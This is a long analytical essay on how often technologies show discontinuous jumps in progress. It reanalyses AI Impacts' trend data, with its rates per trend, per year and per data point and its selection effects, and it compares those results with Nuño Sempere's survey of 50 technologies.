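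The pyramid's three trends all track the height of structures, and they were identical until after it was built. If AI Impacts had tracked a fourth version, such as the tallest stone structure, the pyramid would probably have produced another jump. That would have raised the share of trends with a jump without adding any information about technology.

Counting events, as Grace preferred, avoids this duplication, but a count of events has no natural denominator. Ten events in 38 trends is not a probability, because one event can affect several trends and one trend can contain several events. The researchers still had to divide by the number of trends to estimate how often jumps occur.

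Counting areas instead of trends also reduces the duplication. AI Impacts divided its trends into about 21 areas, such as structure heights or explosives. It did not publish shares by area, but they can be calculated from its results.

| | Share of 38 trends | Areas with at least one | Share of 21 areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any jump | 53% | 14 | 67% |
| Large | 39% | 11 | 52% |
| Robust | 42% | 10 | 48% |
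| Large and robust | 32% | 9 | 43% |

The shares go up even though the pyramid and the Great Eastern now count only once each, because the trends without jumps also overlap. Four of those trends are about syphilis, three about particle accelerators and three about telecommunications, so the ten become three areas without jumps.

An area with several trends has several chances to contain a jump. Structure heights would count as an area with a jump even if only one of its four trends had contained one. The 43% therefore measures something slightly different from the 32%, namely how often a search through a few metrics in one field turned up at least one large, clear jump.

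The boundaries between areas are debatable too. AI Impacts counts the three trends in Atlantic speed as separate areas despite their shared history. Combining them leaves seven of 19 areas (37%) with a large and robust jump.

The share of trends with a jump depends less on the choice of curve than the number of events does. If every trend is assumed to be exponential, the number of events behind large and robust jumps falls from ten to five, but the number of trends with such a jump falls from 12 to nine, or 24% of the trends. The trends for altitude, bridge spans and superconductors no longer have a large and robust jump. The military trend still has the one from the 1919 flight, and the message trend still has the one from the first telegraph cable.

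The number of trends is also small. Even if the 38 trends had been independent and randomly chosen, finding jumps in 12 of them would give a standard 95% interval of about 19% to 47% for the true share. The trends overlap, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### Why AI Impacts calls the share an upper bound

AI Impacts did not present 32% as the chance that an ordinary technology trend contains a large and robust jump. It described its results as a loose upper bound for similar trends. The argument has three steps:

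1. The researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.
2. Trends picked in this way contain jumps more often than ordinary trends do.
3. The share among ordinary trends is therefore lower than the share the researchers found.

AI Impacts' first listed criterion for choosing areas and metrics was that abrupt progress seemed likely, and it expected the collection to be "heavily skewed" towards large jumps. It wanted to learn how easily one can find large jumps and in what situations they arise. Measuring their frequency in a well-defined class of trends would have been much harder, partly because good data are rarely available.

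The second step depends on whether people can tell that a trend contains a jump before anyone has measured it. The project had many false leads and unexpected finds, so Grace concluded that its deliberate searches for jumps had not been very effective.

If so, the selected trends may resemble ordinary ones more than AI Impacts assumed, and the true share may not be far below 32%. But even inaccurate selection could have some effect. Someone who suggests building heights because of the Burj Khalifa has at least noticed one unusually tall building, and most trends have no comparable standout.

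The conclusion also assumes that the researchers found the jumps that occurred, but they may have missed some where the data were incomplete or covered a short period. Leaving out the seven trends with too little data to classify raises the share with any jump from 53% to 65%, and the share with a large and robust jump from 32% to 39%.

The two problems work in opposite directions. Selection makes the reported share too high as an estimate for ordinary trends, while missed jumps make it too low. Ignoring false alarms, the relationship is:

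share among ordinary trends = reported share / (selection effect × fraction found)

The selection effect is how many times more common jumps are among the selected trends than among ordinary ones. The fraction found is the share of selected trends with a jump in which the researchers detected the jump.

Suppose selection tripled the share and the researchers detected a jump in 80% of the trends that had one. The share among ordinary trends would then be 32% / (3 × 0.8), or about 13%. If selection raised the share by only a fifth and the researchers detected a jump in 60% of the trends that had one, the share among ordinary trends would be about 44%, above the supposed upper bound. AI Impacts did not estimate either quantity, so these numbers are only illustrations.

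The upper bound therefore holds only if selection mattered more than missed jumps. That seems likely for large and robust jumps in well-documented modern trends, because such jumps are hard to overlook. It is less certain for moderate jumps, or for jumps before about 1800, when a record may have only a few data points.

The argument is safer if limited to what a similar search would find. If AI Impacts had searched ordinary trends with the same effort, using equally incomplete data over equally short periods, it would probably have found a large and robust jump in fewer than 32% of them. This is a weaker claim than saying that fewer than 32% of trends contain such a jump somewhere in their history. AI Impacts' own wording is close to the weaker claim, since it refers to a jump somewhere "in a chunk of its history".

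Neither version gives an estimate of how far below 32% the true share is. Grace wrote that she would like to see a more random sample of trends. A survey with a less selective sample, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, gives a rough estimate of 4 in 50 technologies.

### Differences between kinds of metric

The share varies greatly with the kind of metric. Feature metrics measure single qualities, such as a ship's size or a light source's intensity, while performance metrics measure how well a product serves its main purpose. The last column of the table combines the rarer categories, including measures of whole industries and of society.

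| | Product features | Technical features | Product performance | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trends | 16 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Jumps | 73 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Jumps per trend | 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Trends with a jump | 13 (81%) | 4 (50%) | 2 (33%) | 1 (13%) |
| Large jumps | 32 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Trends with a large jump | 11 (69%) | 3 (38%) | 0 | 1 (13%) |

Trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. The shares of trends with at least one jump were proportionally closer, at 81% and 32%. Much of the gap in the averages therefore arises because, among trends that had any jumps, those in product features had more of them.

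To explain why progress might be smoother on the measures people care about most, AI Impacts imagined guns that become a hundred times more useful once their bullets travel faster than 500 metres per second. If existing guns reach only 100 metres per second, manufacturers will be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to pass the threshold. The new gun may then be a large jump in bullet speed, but it will also be far more expensive, so value for money will show little sudden improvement.

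The table fits this theory, since single features jumped more often than overall performance. None of the six performance trends had a large jump. If each had the same 39% chance of one as the project's trends in general, the probability of finding none would be about 5%. This suggests a real difference, but six trends is a very small sample.

Grace gave two reasons why the selection of trends could have produced the pattern. One is that people may be better at spotting jumps in some kinds of metric than in others. An unusually tall building, for example, is easier to notice than a sudden improvement in the full cost of a medical treatment. Two kinds of metric could then jump equally often, but most of the jumps people suggested for one kind would be real, while most of those suggested for the other would be mistakes.

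Ease of measurement could have a similar effect. Product features are relatively easy to measure, so researchers are more likely to study them and to detect any jumps in them.

Grace also suggested that if product features really do jump more often, the project's focus on them is some evidence that the researchers succeeded in choosing trends with jumps. This would support the second step of the upper-bound argument. But the reasoning assumes that product features jump more often, so it can't also be independent evidence that they do.

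The pattern also depends heavily on structures, ships and Atlantic crossings, the three subjects that dominate the overall count. The totals for product features match if they include all eleven trends for these subjects, which would then account for 62 of the 73 jumps. Only two of the other five product features had any jump, a share of 40%, which is between the shares for technical features and product performance. It is reasonable to conclude that trends for the three subjects have jumped often, but there is much less evidence that trends for product features in general do.

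Grace noticed a similar pattern when comparing trends by shape. All ten trends that looked linear at some times and exponential at others had jumps, compared with about half of those with a consistent shape. Irregular progress may produce more jumps, but a jump also makes a trend look irregular and can lead researchers to change the curve they use.

### How AI Impacts changed its view

AI Impacts started with few examples. In January 2015, it knew of only a couple of very large jumps and a couple of smaller ones (Grace 2015).

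Three years later, AI Impacts still thought jumps were rare. Its page on the likelihood of abrupt progress in AI, dated 23 February 2018, refers to an "extremely low base rate for all technologies". The group had verified around five jumps of more than about ten years and knew of several other likely cases, but had not finished investigating.

A footnote on that page lists the cases they had documented: nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster aeroplanes. AI Impacts later dropped rocket cars from the main count when it compared land speed records with one long linear trend. The other three remain among the 15 events behind robust jumps.

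An interim version of the project page reported 68 jumps across 17 trends, including 37 large jumps across 13 trends. The final version, from April 2020, has 88 jumps, 39 of them large, so moderate jumps account for 18 of the net increase of 20.

These results led Grace to call jumps "more common than I thought previously". She cited the good examples that had turned up since and the less remarkable ones that systematic measurement detected.

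The rise from about five jumps to 88 exaggerates the change, because 68 of the 88 were not robust and most of the early examples were striking cases. Comparing the early examples with the 15 events behind robust jumps is fairer, and still shows about a threefold increase. The researchers found these additional clear cases by looking at more technologies, not by better measuring small or ambiguous departures.

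AI Impacts had found few jumps when it made its early judgement, but it also gave no figure for how many trends it had examined or how long their records were. The 2020 totals provided the first basis for calculating a share. That share, 53%, is consistent with jumps being rare in technology generally, because the trends were selected and many covered centuries. AI Impacts' yearly rates are also far lower than its rates per trend.

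AI Impacts did not add the new results to its page about AI. It updated that page on 26 May 2020, six weeks after Grace announced the final totals, but the text still gives the group's 2018 view, with around five verified examples and an extremely low base rate.

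## Rates per year, per data point and per unit of progress

The share of trends with a jump doesn't measure how often jumps happened, because a trend that jumped once in 12,000 years counts the same as one that jumped once in 82 years. AI Impacts therefore also calculated how often large, robust jumps occurred per year and per new data point, and how much of all progress came from them.

| Large, robust jumps | Average trend | Average among trends with at least one | Question it answers |
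|---|---|---|---|
| Number per year | 0.1% | 0.2% | How likely is one in a given year? |
| Share of new data points | 1.4% | 4.9% | How likely is the next data point to be one? |
| Share of total progress | 14% | 38% | How likely is it that a metric passed a given level in one? |
| Share of progress on a logarithmic scale | 16% | not given | The same, with progress measured in proportional terms |

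The figures for trends with at least one such jump are of limited use to forecasters, who don't know in advance whether a trend will have one. Like the shares per trend, all the rates are probably too high for technology in general.

### Averaging and pooling

To get the 0.1%, AI Impacts divided the number of large, robust jumps in each trend by the number of years in that trend's record, then averaged the results. It included only trends for which this seemed reasonable, and left out cases where it had looked at a single development.

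The project page also gives a much lower pooled rate of around 0.02% a year, which is the total number of jumps divided by the total number of trend-years. A trend-year is one year of recorded history of one trend.

average rate = (j₁/y₁ + j₂/y₂ + … + jₙ/yₙ) / n

pooled rate = (j₁ + j₂ + … + jₙ) / (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ)

Here j is the number of jumps in a trend, y is the number of years in its record, and n is the number of trends.

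The two methods can give very different answers. Suppose there are only two trends:

- Trend A has a record of 100 years and one jump, a rate of 1% a year.
- Trend B has a record of 9,900 years and no jumps, a rate of 0%.

The average rate is 0.5% a year. The pooled rate is one jump in 10,000 years, or 0.01% a year, fifty times lower. If a single older data point extends Trend B by another 10,000 years, the pooled rate halves and the average stays the same.

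Both methods are valid. The average is the chance of a jump in a year picked at random from a randomly chosen trend. The pooled rate is the chance of a jump in a year picked at random from all the records combined, and that year will usually come from the longest record.

Averaging has the opposite weakness, because a short record with one jump can dominate the average. The superconductor record covers 82 years, from 1911 to 1993, so its one large, robust jump gives a rate of 1.2% a year. The George Washington Bridge gives the bridge trend a rate of only 0.05% a year, because that record starts in 27 BC.

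An approximate reconstruction from the dates of the records gives an average yearly rate of 0.07% to 0.09%, depending on whether it includes the two trends for the Great Eastern. This is consistent with the published 0.1%. Without superconductors, the average would be only 0.02% to 0.05%, so it depends heavily on one discovery in one fairly short record.

### What the 0.02% counts

AI Impacts' pooled rate of 0.02% a year appears to cover all 88 jumps of ten years or more, including those that Grace did not consider robust. AI Impacts doesn't specify which jumps the rate includes, but the trends in its spreadsheet and case studies add up to about 407,000 trend-years. Dividing the 88 jumps by that total gives 0.022% a year, while dividing the 14 large, robust jumps by it gives 0.003%.

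The 0.1% and 0.02% rates therefore cover different sets of jumps and also combine the trends differently. For large, robust jumps alone, the pooled rate is about one-thirtieth of the average rate, not one-fifth.

The altitude record accounts for about 87% of the trend-years because it starts in 350,000 BC, with a height of 25 metres, and continues for nearly 352,000 years. The earliest of its six jumps was in 1784. AI Impacts warned that the pooled rate depends heavily on how often it includes thousands of years of poor data at the start of a record.

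The table shows how much the starting dates matter. The figures are approximate, and AI Impacts did not publish them.

| Years included | Trend-years | Jumps of any kind per year | Large, robust jumps per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of every record | 407,000 | 0.02% | 0.003% |
| The same, but altitude only from 1783 | 55,000 | 0.16% | 0.025% |
| Only years since 1800 | 3,400 | 1.9% | 0.3% |

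Shortening the altitude record alone raises the pooled rate about sevenfold, and using only the years since 1800 raises it about ninetyfold. The 0.025% for large, robust jumps is also close to AI Impacts' published figure, but it leaves out most of the altitude record, while the published figure covers all years of every metric.

The pooled rate of 0.02% is nearly useless for forecasting modern technology, because most of its denominator comes from a period for which almost nobody knows how high people were sending objects, let alone whether progress was smooth.

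### The chance over a century

If the chance of a large, robust jump is the same every year, the chance of at least one in n years is:

1 − (1 − yearly rate)ⁿ

At 0.1% a year, this comes to about 1% in a decade, 10% in a century and 63% in a thousand years.

*A prior for technological discontinuities* gives a yearly rate of about 1% for technologies that have a jump at some point, but it advises caution about this kind of conversion because there might be a minimum wait between an invention and its first jump. The chance of a jump might also differ between the inventor's generation and later ones.

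AI Impacts' records do not fit a constant rate of 0.1% per year. The altitude trend and the three longest trends in structure height each had exactly one large, robust jump. At that rate, the altitude trend would have had about 350 since 350,000 BC, and each of the three structure-height trends would have had about 12 since 10,000 BC.

A rate of 0.1% a year is too low for the period since 1800. It would have produced three or four large, robust jumps in the 3,400 trend-years since then, but the researchers found 11, caused by nine events. That is a rate of 0.3% a year, which would give a trend about a 26% chance of such a jump per century.

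Some of the modern records end with a jump, which makes this rate too high. The explosives record stops in 1945 with nuclear weapons, and the military payload record stops in 1957 with the first intercontinental missile. The Great Eastern is the last point in its two trends. Extending all of these records to 2020 without another jump would lower the rate only to about 0.28%.

### When the jumps happened

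The next table counts the jumps in the project's spreadsheet by date. It counts an event that caused several robust jumps only once.

| Period | Jumps of any kind | Events behind robust jumps | Events behind large, robust jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1800 | 23 | 1 | 1 |
| 1800–1849 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1850–1899 | 24 | 5 | 3 |
| 1900–1949 | 19 | 4 | 4 |
| 1950–1999 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Since 2000 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

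About three-quarters of all the jumps came after 1800, as did 14 of the 15 events behind robust jumps. Grace thought faster progress or better records might explain this. The rule against counting developments with too little earlier data also excludes more early developments than recent ones.

A balloon flight in 1803 shows how much the earlier record matters. It was a jump of about 1,700 years in the trend for the altitude of objects, but AI Impacts did not assess the flight when it later studied the altitudes people had reached.

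The discovery in 1999 of three mummified children on the summit of Llullaillaco, a mountain in South America, changed what archaeologists knew about early mountaineering. The children had died there in an Incan ritual around 1500, at 6,739 metres. Incan climbers may have gone higher, but they left no written record of their ascents, so there was no reliable earlier trend to compare the balloon's altitude with.

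Missing data can also create false jumps. Of the 23 jumps before 1800, Grace accepted only the three from the Pyramid of Djoser as robust, so the early figures are too uncertain to show whether jumps were rarer then.

Seven of the nine robust events since 1900 happened by 1960, which is weak evidence that the rate declined. If each event had been equally likely to fall in either half of the period from 1900 to 2020, there would have been about a 9% chance of at least seven falling in the first half.

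Using 1960 as the dividing line also makes the decline look steeper. The three half-centuries from 1850 to 1999 had five, four and four robust events. Yuri Gagarin's 1961 spaceflight, which is not among the nine, came just after that line.

The number of events stayed steady, but the rate per trend may have fallen slightly, because the researchers had data for more than 20 trends in the second half of the 20th century, compared with about 16 in the second half of the 19th. But many of the later records cover only part of the period.

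Measuring jumps in years of progress may also cause surveys to miss recent ones, since the faster a metric is already growing, the more a new development must improve it to count as a jump. If a metric grows by 1% a year, a jump of a hundred years of progress multiplies it by 2.7. At 10% a year, a jump of a hundred years multiplies it by almost 14,000.

Airspeed shows the same problem in a linear trend. According to AI Impacts, the record was rising by an average of 16 miles per hour a year before the Fairey Delta 2 in 1956, and by 129 afterwards. At the faster rate, another jump of ten years' progress would have required a gain of at least 1,290 miles per hour, which is more than the Fairey Delta 2's full speed of 1,132. The lack of later jumps in airspeed therefore doesn't mean that progress became more gradual.

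### The chance that the next data point is a jump

About one data point in 70 was a large, robust jump. In trends that had at least one such jump, the rate was about one in 20. A rate per data point is useful to someone who expects a new record and wants to know how likely it is to be a large jump.

The rate per data point avoids much of the trouble with ancient history because periods without progress do not affect it. The long gap after the pyramids, for example, adds thousands of trend-years to the height trends but no data points.

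The rate per data point depends on how many small improvements the researchers recorded. In the spreadsheet, airspeed has 60 data points before its only jump, while explosives have five before nuclear weapons. A complete list of chemical explosives would add many data points but no known jump, so the rate for explosives would fall even though their history had not changed.

A data point also means different things in different trends. In airspeed it is a new record, in chess it is the best rating at the end of a year, and in book production it can cover a whole century. The 1.4% averages all of these, so it is not exactly the chance that a new record is a jump.

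### The share of progress made in jumps

Grace interpreted the 14% as the chance that a given level of progress arose in a large, robust jump. This is much higher than 0.1% a year, but the two figures are compatible.

Suppose a metric rises slowly from 0 to 100 over a thousand years, except in one year, when it jumps from 40 to 54. A year picked at random has a 0.1% chance of being the year of the jump, but a level picked at random between 0 and 100 has a 14% chance of being one that the metric passed during the jump.

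The appropriate rate depends on the forecaster's question. The yearly rate helps to estimate whether a jump will happen soon. The share of progress is more relevant to whether a technology will reach some important level suddenly or gradually, and using the yearly rate for that question would make a sudden arrival seem much too unlikely. The 14% does not help to predict when the technology will reach that level.

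This use of the 14% assumes that the important level is as likely as any other level to fall within a jump. The scale used to measure progress also matters. Each additional unit counts the same on an ordinary scale, whereas each doubling counts the same on a logarithmic scale, so that going from 1 to 2 is as much progress as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

The averages on the two scales are similar, at 14% and 16%, but the scales can give very different figures for an individual trend. The examples in the table are calculated from the recorded values and are not among AI Impacts' published results.

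| Jump | Period covered | Share of progress, ordinary scale | Share of progress, logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 800–1945 | over 99.9% | 86% |
| Nuclear weapons, with later explosives included | 800–1960 | 0.1% | 48% |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | about 1000–1866 | 99% | 46% |
| George Washington Bridge | 27 BC–1998 | 26% | 15% |
| Paris Gun | 350,000 BC–1957 | less than 0.01% | 5% |

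When a metric grows very quickly, nearly all its progress on a linear scale comes at the end. The first nuclear weapons account for almost all the progress in explosives up to 1945, but about a thousandth of the progress up to 1960, when the best explosive was about 5 million times as powerful as TNT.

On a logarithmic scale, the same change reduces the share from 86% to 48%, a drop that is still large but far smaller. The 16% is therefore a better guide than the 14% for metrics that grow exponentially, because the 14% depends more on where each record happened to stop.

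### Changes in the pace of progress

The yearly rate would also mislead forecasters if one jump made further fast progress more likely. Grace tentatively linked jumps to sharp changes in the growth rate. In 14 of the 15 trends that had such a change, it coincided with a jump.

The pace of progress in superconductors, book production and airspeed changed at about the time of a jump. The land speed record is probably the exception, since jet-powered cars brought much faster progress but AI Impacts counted no jumps in its main results.

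If so, 14 of the 20 trends with a jump had a sharp change in pace, compared with one of the 18 trends without. Excluding the seven trends that had too little data changes the second figure to one of 11, and the difference is still hard to dismiss as chance.

Grace's 70% is a share of trends, so it doesn't measure how often a jump leads to faster progress. Many trends had several jumps, and only one had to coincide with a change in pace for the trend to count. The Great Eastern was a large, robust jump, but nobody built a longer ship for 41 years.

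The method may also have produced part of the link. AI Impacts generally waits until the third point before adopting a faster rate, so the first two points may count as jumps even if progress has simply moved to a faster, steady rate.

Superconductors show how large this effect can be. After the pace of progress rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year, one year's progress equalled about 14 years at the old pace. A record set one year after the last, at the new pace, would therefore count as a jump of about 13 years. This change of pace cannot explain the 140-year jump of 1987, but similar changes could explain many moderate jumps in other trends.

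The size of a jump can depend heavily on when researchers accept that the pace of progress has changed. AI Impacts calculated that the altitude of Gagarin's flight was 23 years ahead of the trend set by rocket-powered aircraft. The most recent of these, the X-15, had been improving faster than its predecessors, and Gagarin was only five years ahead of the X-15's own trend. AI Impacts used the longer trend because the X-15 had set just two records, one of them only two weeks before his flight.

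Grace did not measure the changes in pace carefully, and she left open whether they were abrupt or gradual. A proper check would need to compare, separately for each jump, the growth before it with the growth some years afterwards, leaving out the jump itself.

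## A second survey: fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection bias in AI Impacts' trends by starting from a list that other people had made for another purpose (*Techprior database broad vs specific categories*, 2020). He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology and asked whether each had ever had a jump. He judged that 12 (24%) had a "big" one.

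The Wikipedia editors probably weren't thinking about jumps, so they had no obvious reason to favour technologies that had progressed abruptly. Their list includes aviation and nuclear technology, but also candle making, condoms and roller coasters.

### Judging without measuring

Sempere read briefly about each technology, mostly in its Wikipedia article, and used his own judgement instead of collecting data on how it had improved. This let him cover technologies that nobody had measured well, whereas AI Impacts had often given up on a suggestion for lack of data. But he did not measure the jumps in years of progress, and he did not define "big", "medium" or "small" numerically.

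| | Big | Medium | Small | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had a jump | 11 | 5 | 3 | 19 |
| May have had a jump | 1 | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| Probably had no jump | – | – | – | 18 |

The 24% depends little on the uncertain cases, because most of them are small and only one, the transistor, is among the 12 big jumps. But even if the list were a random sample, 12 out of 50 would give a 95% interval of about 14% to 37%.

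He acknowledged that the list might over-represent technologies that come easily to mind or that matter in English-speaking countries. He worried more about his own judgement, because someone interested in jumps may see too many of them. He suggested combining the assessments of many people to reduce this effect.

He wrote in his notes that chromatography and bladed weapons were "pretty unknown" to him, and that he was particularly unsure about oscilloscopes. All three are among the 18 technologies that probably had no jump, so a specialist might have raised the count of jumps as well as lowered it.

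The list also contains some odd entries. The technologies counted as having no jump include perpetual motion machines, none of which has ever worked, and nanotechnology, which Sempere thought had hardly started.

### The twelve big jumps

The table lists the 12 technologies in order of how long each took to reach its first big jump. The last column measures time from 1750, or from the technology's first mention if that came later.

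| Technology | Development behind the jump | First mention | Year of jump | Wait from first mention (years) | Wait from 1750 or later start (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA | The invention itself | 1971 | 1984 | 13 | 13 |
| Nuclear technology | First nuclear weapons | 1914 | 1945 | 31 | 31 |
| Transistor | The MOSFET, a type suited to integrated circuits | 1925 | 1957 | 32 | 32 |
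| Radar | Very fast development in wartime | 1887 | 1934 | 47 | 47 |
| Radio | Cheaper sets with transistors | 1892 | 1957 | 65 | 65 |
| Spaceflight | Start of the space race | 1865 | 1957 | 92 | 92 |
| Automobile | Ford's faster production | 1672 | 1913 | 241 | 163 |
| Rockets | More efficient nozzles | 969 | 1888 | 919 | 138 |
| Aluminium | Cheaper refining | 500 BC | 1886 | 2,386 | 136 |
| Printing | Gutenberg's press | 1000 BC | 1450 | 2,450 | left out |
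| Aviation | The Wright brothers | 630 BC | 1902 | 2,532 | 152 |
| Petroleum | Start of large-scale use | 2000 BC | 1850 | 3,850 | 100 |
| Average | | | | 1,055 | 88 |

Some of these jumps are falls in price, some are inventions, and the one in petroleum is a rise in use. Sempere marked the jumps in nuclear technology, spaceflight and the polymerase chain reaction as occurring at the start of each technology. AI Impacts would have counted such a start only if it also broke an existing trend, as nuclear weapons did in explosive power.

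The 12 are not fully independent either. The jump in radio came from transistors, which are also among the 12, and both jumps are dated 1957. Some of the dates are also debatable. The jump in radar is attributed to wartime development but dated 1934, five years before the Second World War began in Europe.

In a later online discussion, one commenter called 24% "pretty reasonable" as the chance of a big jump at some point in a field's history, but questioned several of the cases. He expected the use of a product to rise suddenly whenever it replaces something worse, so he thought heating or long-distance travel would be a better test for petroleum. He also pointed out that the MOSFET was at first slower and less reliable than the rival type of transistor, and that its advantages took decades of further work to appear. Another commenter added that computing power per dollar had grown at almost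 the same rate before and after the MOSFET's invention. If petroleum and the MOSFET were not counted as big jumps, the share would be 20%.

Someone else objected that almost any development looks continuous if you search the archives for long enough. Sempere replied that he hadn't searched that way. For example, he counted radar as a jump because engineers improved it so quickly during the war, even though they built several versions, each better than the last. He added that if he had explained away some real jumps, 24% would be too low.

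### From 12 technologies to 4

A big jump in this survey differs from a large, robust jump in AI Impacts' results, so to compare the two, he assumed that a third of his 12 cases would pass AI Impacts' test if someone investigated them thoroughly. That gives 4 technologies out of 50, or 8%, which he rounded to about 10%. AI Impacts' figure for its own trends was 32%.

He thought the robustness test was too strict, because it excludes jumps that probably happened but are poorly or ambiguously documented. His example was the fall in book prices after the printing press. He therefore treated 8% and 24% as the ends of a range.

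The assumed third has some support, but it depends on the unit counted. Ten of the 29 events behind AI Impacts' large jumps, or about a third, produced a jump that was also robust. But Sempere counted whole technologies, which are closer to AI Impacts' areas, and nine of the 11 areas with a large jump had one that was also robust. At that rate, about ten of his 12 technologies would have a robust jump, or 20% of the 50. Neither comparison is exact, because he never measured whether his big jumps exceeded a hundred years of progress.

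### Why the yearly rate varies tenfold

Sempere also estimated how likely a jump is in any one year. If the chance is the same every year, it can be estimated from the average wait:

yearly rate = 1 / average wait

The 12 waits average 1,055 years when measured from each technology's first mention, which gives a rate of about 0.1% a year. He thought this average was too long because printing, aluminium and aviation have histories going back thousands of years. The earliest big jump in his data is Gutenberg's press in 1450, and the next is petroleum in 1850, so he suspected that jumps had been uncommon for most of that time.

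He then left out printing and counted each wait from 1750, his date for the start of the Industrial Revolution, or from the technology's first mention if that came later. The 11 remaining waits average 88 years, which gives a rate of about 1% a year.

Almost all of the tenfold difference comes from four technologies. Leaving out printing reduces the average only from 1,055 to 928 years. The new starting date then shortens the combined wait for petroleum, aviation, aluminium and rockets from 9,687 years to 526. It also shortens the wait for automobiles by 78 years, and does not affect the other six technologies, which all began after 1750.

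The median wait changes much less, from about 167 years counted from first mention to 92 years counted from the later starting dates, because a few very long histories can't dominate it. The typical technology in the table therefore waited one or two centuries by either method, and the average of 1,055 years describes none of the technologies well.

The later start is more useful for a forecaster interested in modern technology. An ancient reference to flying is weak evidence that anyone was making progress on it, and including the centuries that follow lowers the rate, as the early altitude records do in AI Impacts' data. But 1750 is also a convenient choice, made after seeing that 11 of the 12 jumps came later.

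His data can't settle whether technologies have a minimum wait before their first jump. At a constant rate based on the 88-year average, about three of the 11 technologies would be expected to have their first big jump within 30 years. Only the polymerase chain reaction did, but even at that constant rate, chance would produce one or none about 13% of the time.

Both rates are also limited to technologies that had a big jump. To get a rate for any technology, Sempere multiplied his 10% chance of a large, robust jump by 1% a year, which gives 0.1% a year. He started from these figures to make a higher estimate for AI.

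Counting the years without a big jump gives a more direct estimate. Suppose each technology's record begins in 1750, or at its first mention if that came later, and ends at its first big jump, or in 2020 if it had none. Excluding printing, the 49 remaining technologies have roughly 9,500 years of history and 11 big jumps between them, which gives each technology a chance of about 0.12% a year. If only a third of the jumps are large and robust, the rate falls to about 0.04%.

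That is far below the 0.3% a year for large, robust jumps in AI Impacts' trends since 1800. The comparison is rough, since one figure rests on a guess and counts only first jumps. Still, if AI Impacts' choice of trends had raised its rate, one would expect a lower rate in a less selective sample like this one.

Sempere noted that his yearly rate counted from first mention, 0.1%, was very close to the 0.1% that AI Impacts published. The match is not good evidence that either rate is right, because his is based on the wait for a first big jump among technologies that had one, while AI Impacts averaged large, robust jumps over trends with and without them.

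### A reply from AI Impacts

A member of the AI Impacts team replied to Sempere in the comments. The commenter thought that 4 in 50 seemed reasonable but might be too high, and described AI Impacts' selection of cases as a filter with five stages:

1. all technologies
2. candidates that someone suggested because they might contain a jump
3. strong candidates, which still looked promising after some brief research
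4. jumps, for which the data showed more than ten years of unexpected progress
5. large and robust jumps.

AI Impacts' 32% is the share of cases at stage 3 that reached stage 5. Sempere's brief reading was more like the earlier part of the filter, so his 24% is roughly the share of all technologies that would reach stage 3. On this view the two surveys do not conflict, and multiplying their results gives the share that would pass the whole filter:

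24% × 32% ≈ 8%

This is the same as Sempere's estimate, since he had assumed that about a third would pass the later stages.

The commenter then checked that assumption against eight technologies that appeared in both surveys. Sempere had rated seven as plausible big jumps and one as a possible medium jump. AI Impacts had found jumps in three of the eight, all large and robust. Excluding the possible medium jump, that is three of seven, or about 43%, which would raise the combined share from 8% to about 10%.

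Sempere took the overlap as a sign that his estimate was about right. He calculated that if the true rate was 32%, there was a 28% chance of finding exactly two jumps in eight technologies and a 27% chance of finding exactly three. His arithmetic is correct, but eight cases are too few to confirm the estimate, because three jumps in eight is compatible with any true rate from about 9% to 76%.

### Broad and narrow technologies

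The commenter expected a lower rate mainly because some categories are broad. Robotics, for example, contains many technologies, while condoms are a fairly narrow subject. As with AI Impacts' areas, a category with more trends has more chances to contain a jump. If a category had ten independent trends, each with a 5% chance of a jump, the chance of at least one jump would be about 40%.

Sempere called this an interesting hypothesis but saw other possible effects of breadth. A broad field may attract more talent and money, but a large advance in one part of it may improve the whole field only slightly. He thought, for example, that a 1% improvement might be easier to make in candle making than in aviation.

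He then classed each of his 50 technologies as broad or narrow, based on whether it had more than one broad subcategory and whether it felt broad to him.

| | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies | 21 | 29 |
| Big jump | 5 (24%) | 7 (24%) |
| Medium jump | 6 (29%) | 3 (10%) |
| Small jump | 3 (14%) | 8 (28%) |
| No jump | 7 (33%) | 11 (38%) |

Breadth made no difference to the share with a big jump. Medium jumps were more common in broad fields, which he thought somewhat consistent with the commenter's idea. But the numbers are small, and a difference at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in ten. The file with this comparison swaps the ratings of the diesel car and the transistor, which doesn't change the totals because both are narrow technologies.

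Big jumps were equally common in broad and narrow fields, which is some evidence against the simplest version of the argument. If broad fields had three times as many independent chances as narrow ones, more than half of them should have had a big jump. But Sempere judged each field as a whole, so he may not have counted jumps confined to one part of it. The commenter's warning still applies to using the 24% for a single metric, such as the speed of an aeroplane, because the survey did not estimate a rate for individual trends.

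The commenter liked the idea of several people doing similar investigations to see whether their results converged, and suggested checking some of Sempere's cases in more depth.

### Two measured cases

Sempere had earlier measured progress in two areas in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. The first was ship size, which he found because someone had suggested the Great Eastern as a surprising case. He warned that an example found this way could provide little evidence about base rates, and proposed going through Wikipedia's lists of branches of engineering and science instead. His later survey took a similar approach.

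He put the Great Eastern about 40 years ahead of its time, rather than AI Impacts' 400, because he counted the years until someone built a longer ship. His method needs no assumption about the shape of the trend, but it only works in hindsight and depends on whether later shipbuilders wanted such a large ship.

The second area was the time needed to travel around the world. He extrapolated the earlier trend in two ways, using the travel time itself and using its logarithm, on which every halving counts as equal progress.

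| Year | Change | Jump using travel time (years) | Jump using its logarithm (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1586 | First two explorers to later followers | 203 | 240 |
| 1870 | Large expeditions to liners and trains | 740 | 1,986 |
| 1931 | Ships and trains to aircraft | 11 | 40.5 |
| 1961 | Military aircraft to Yuri Gagarin's spaceflight | 1 | 27.5 |

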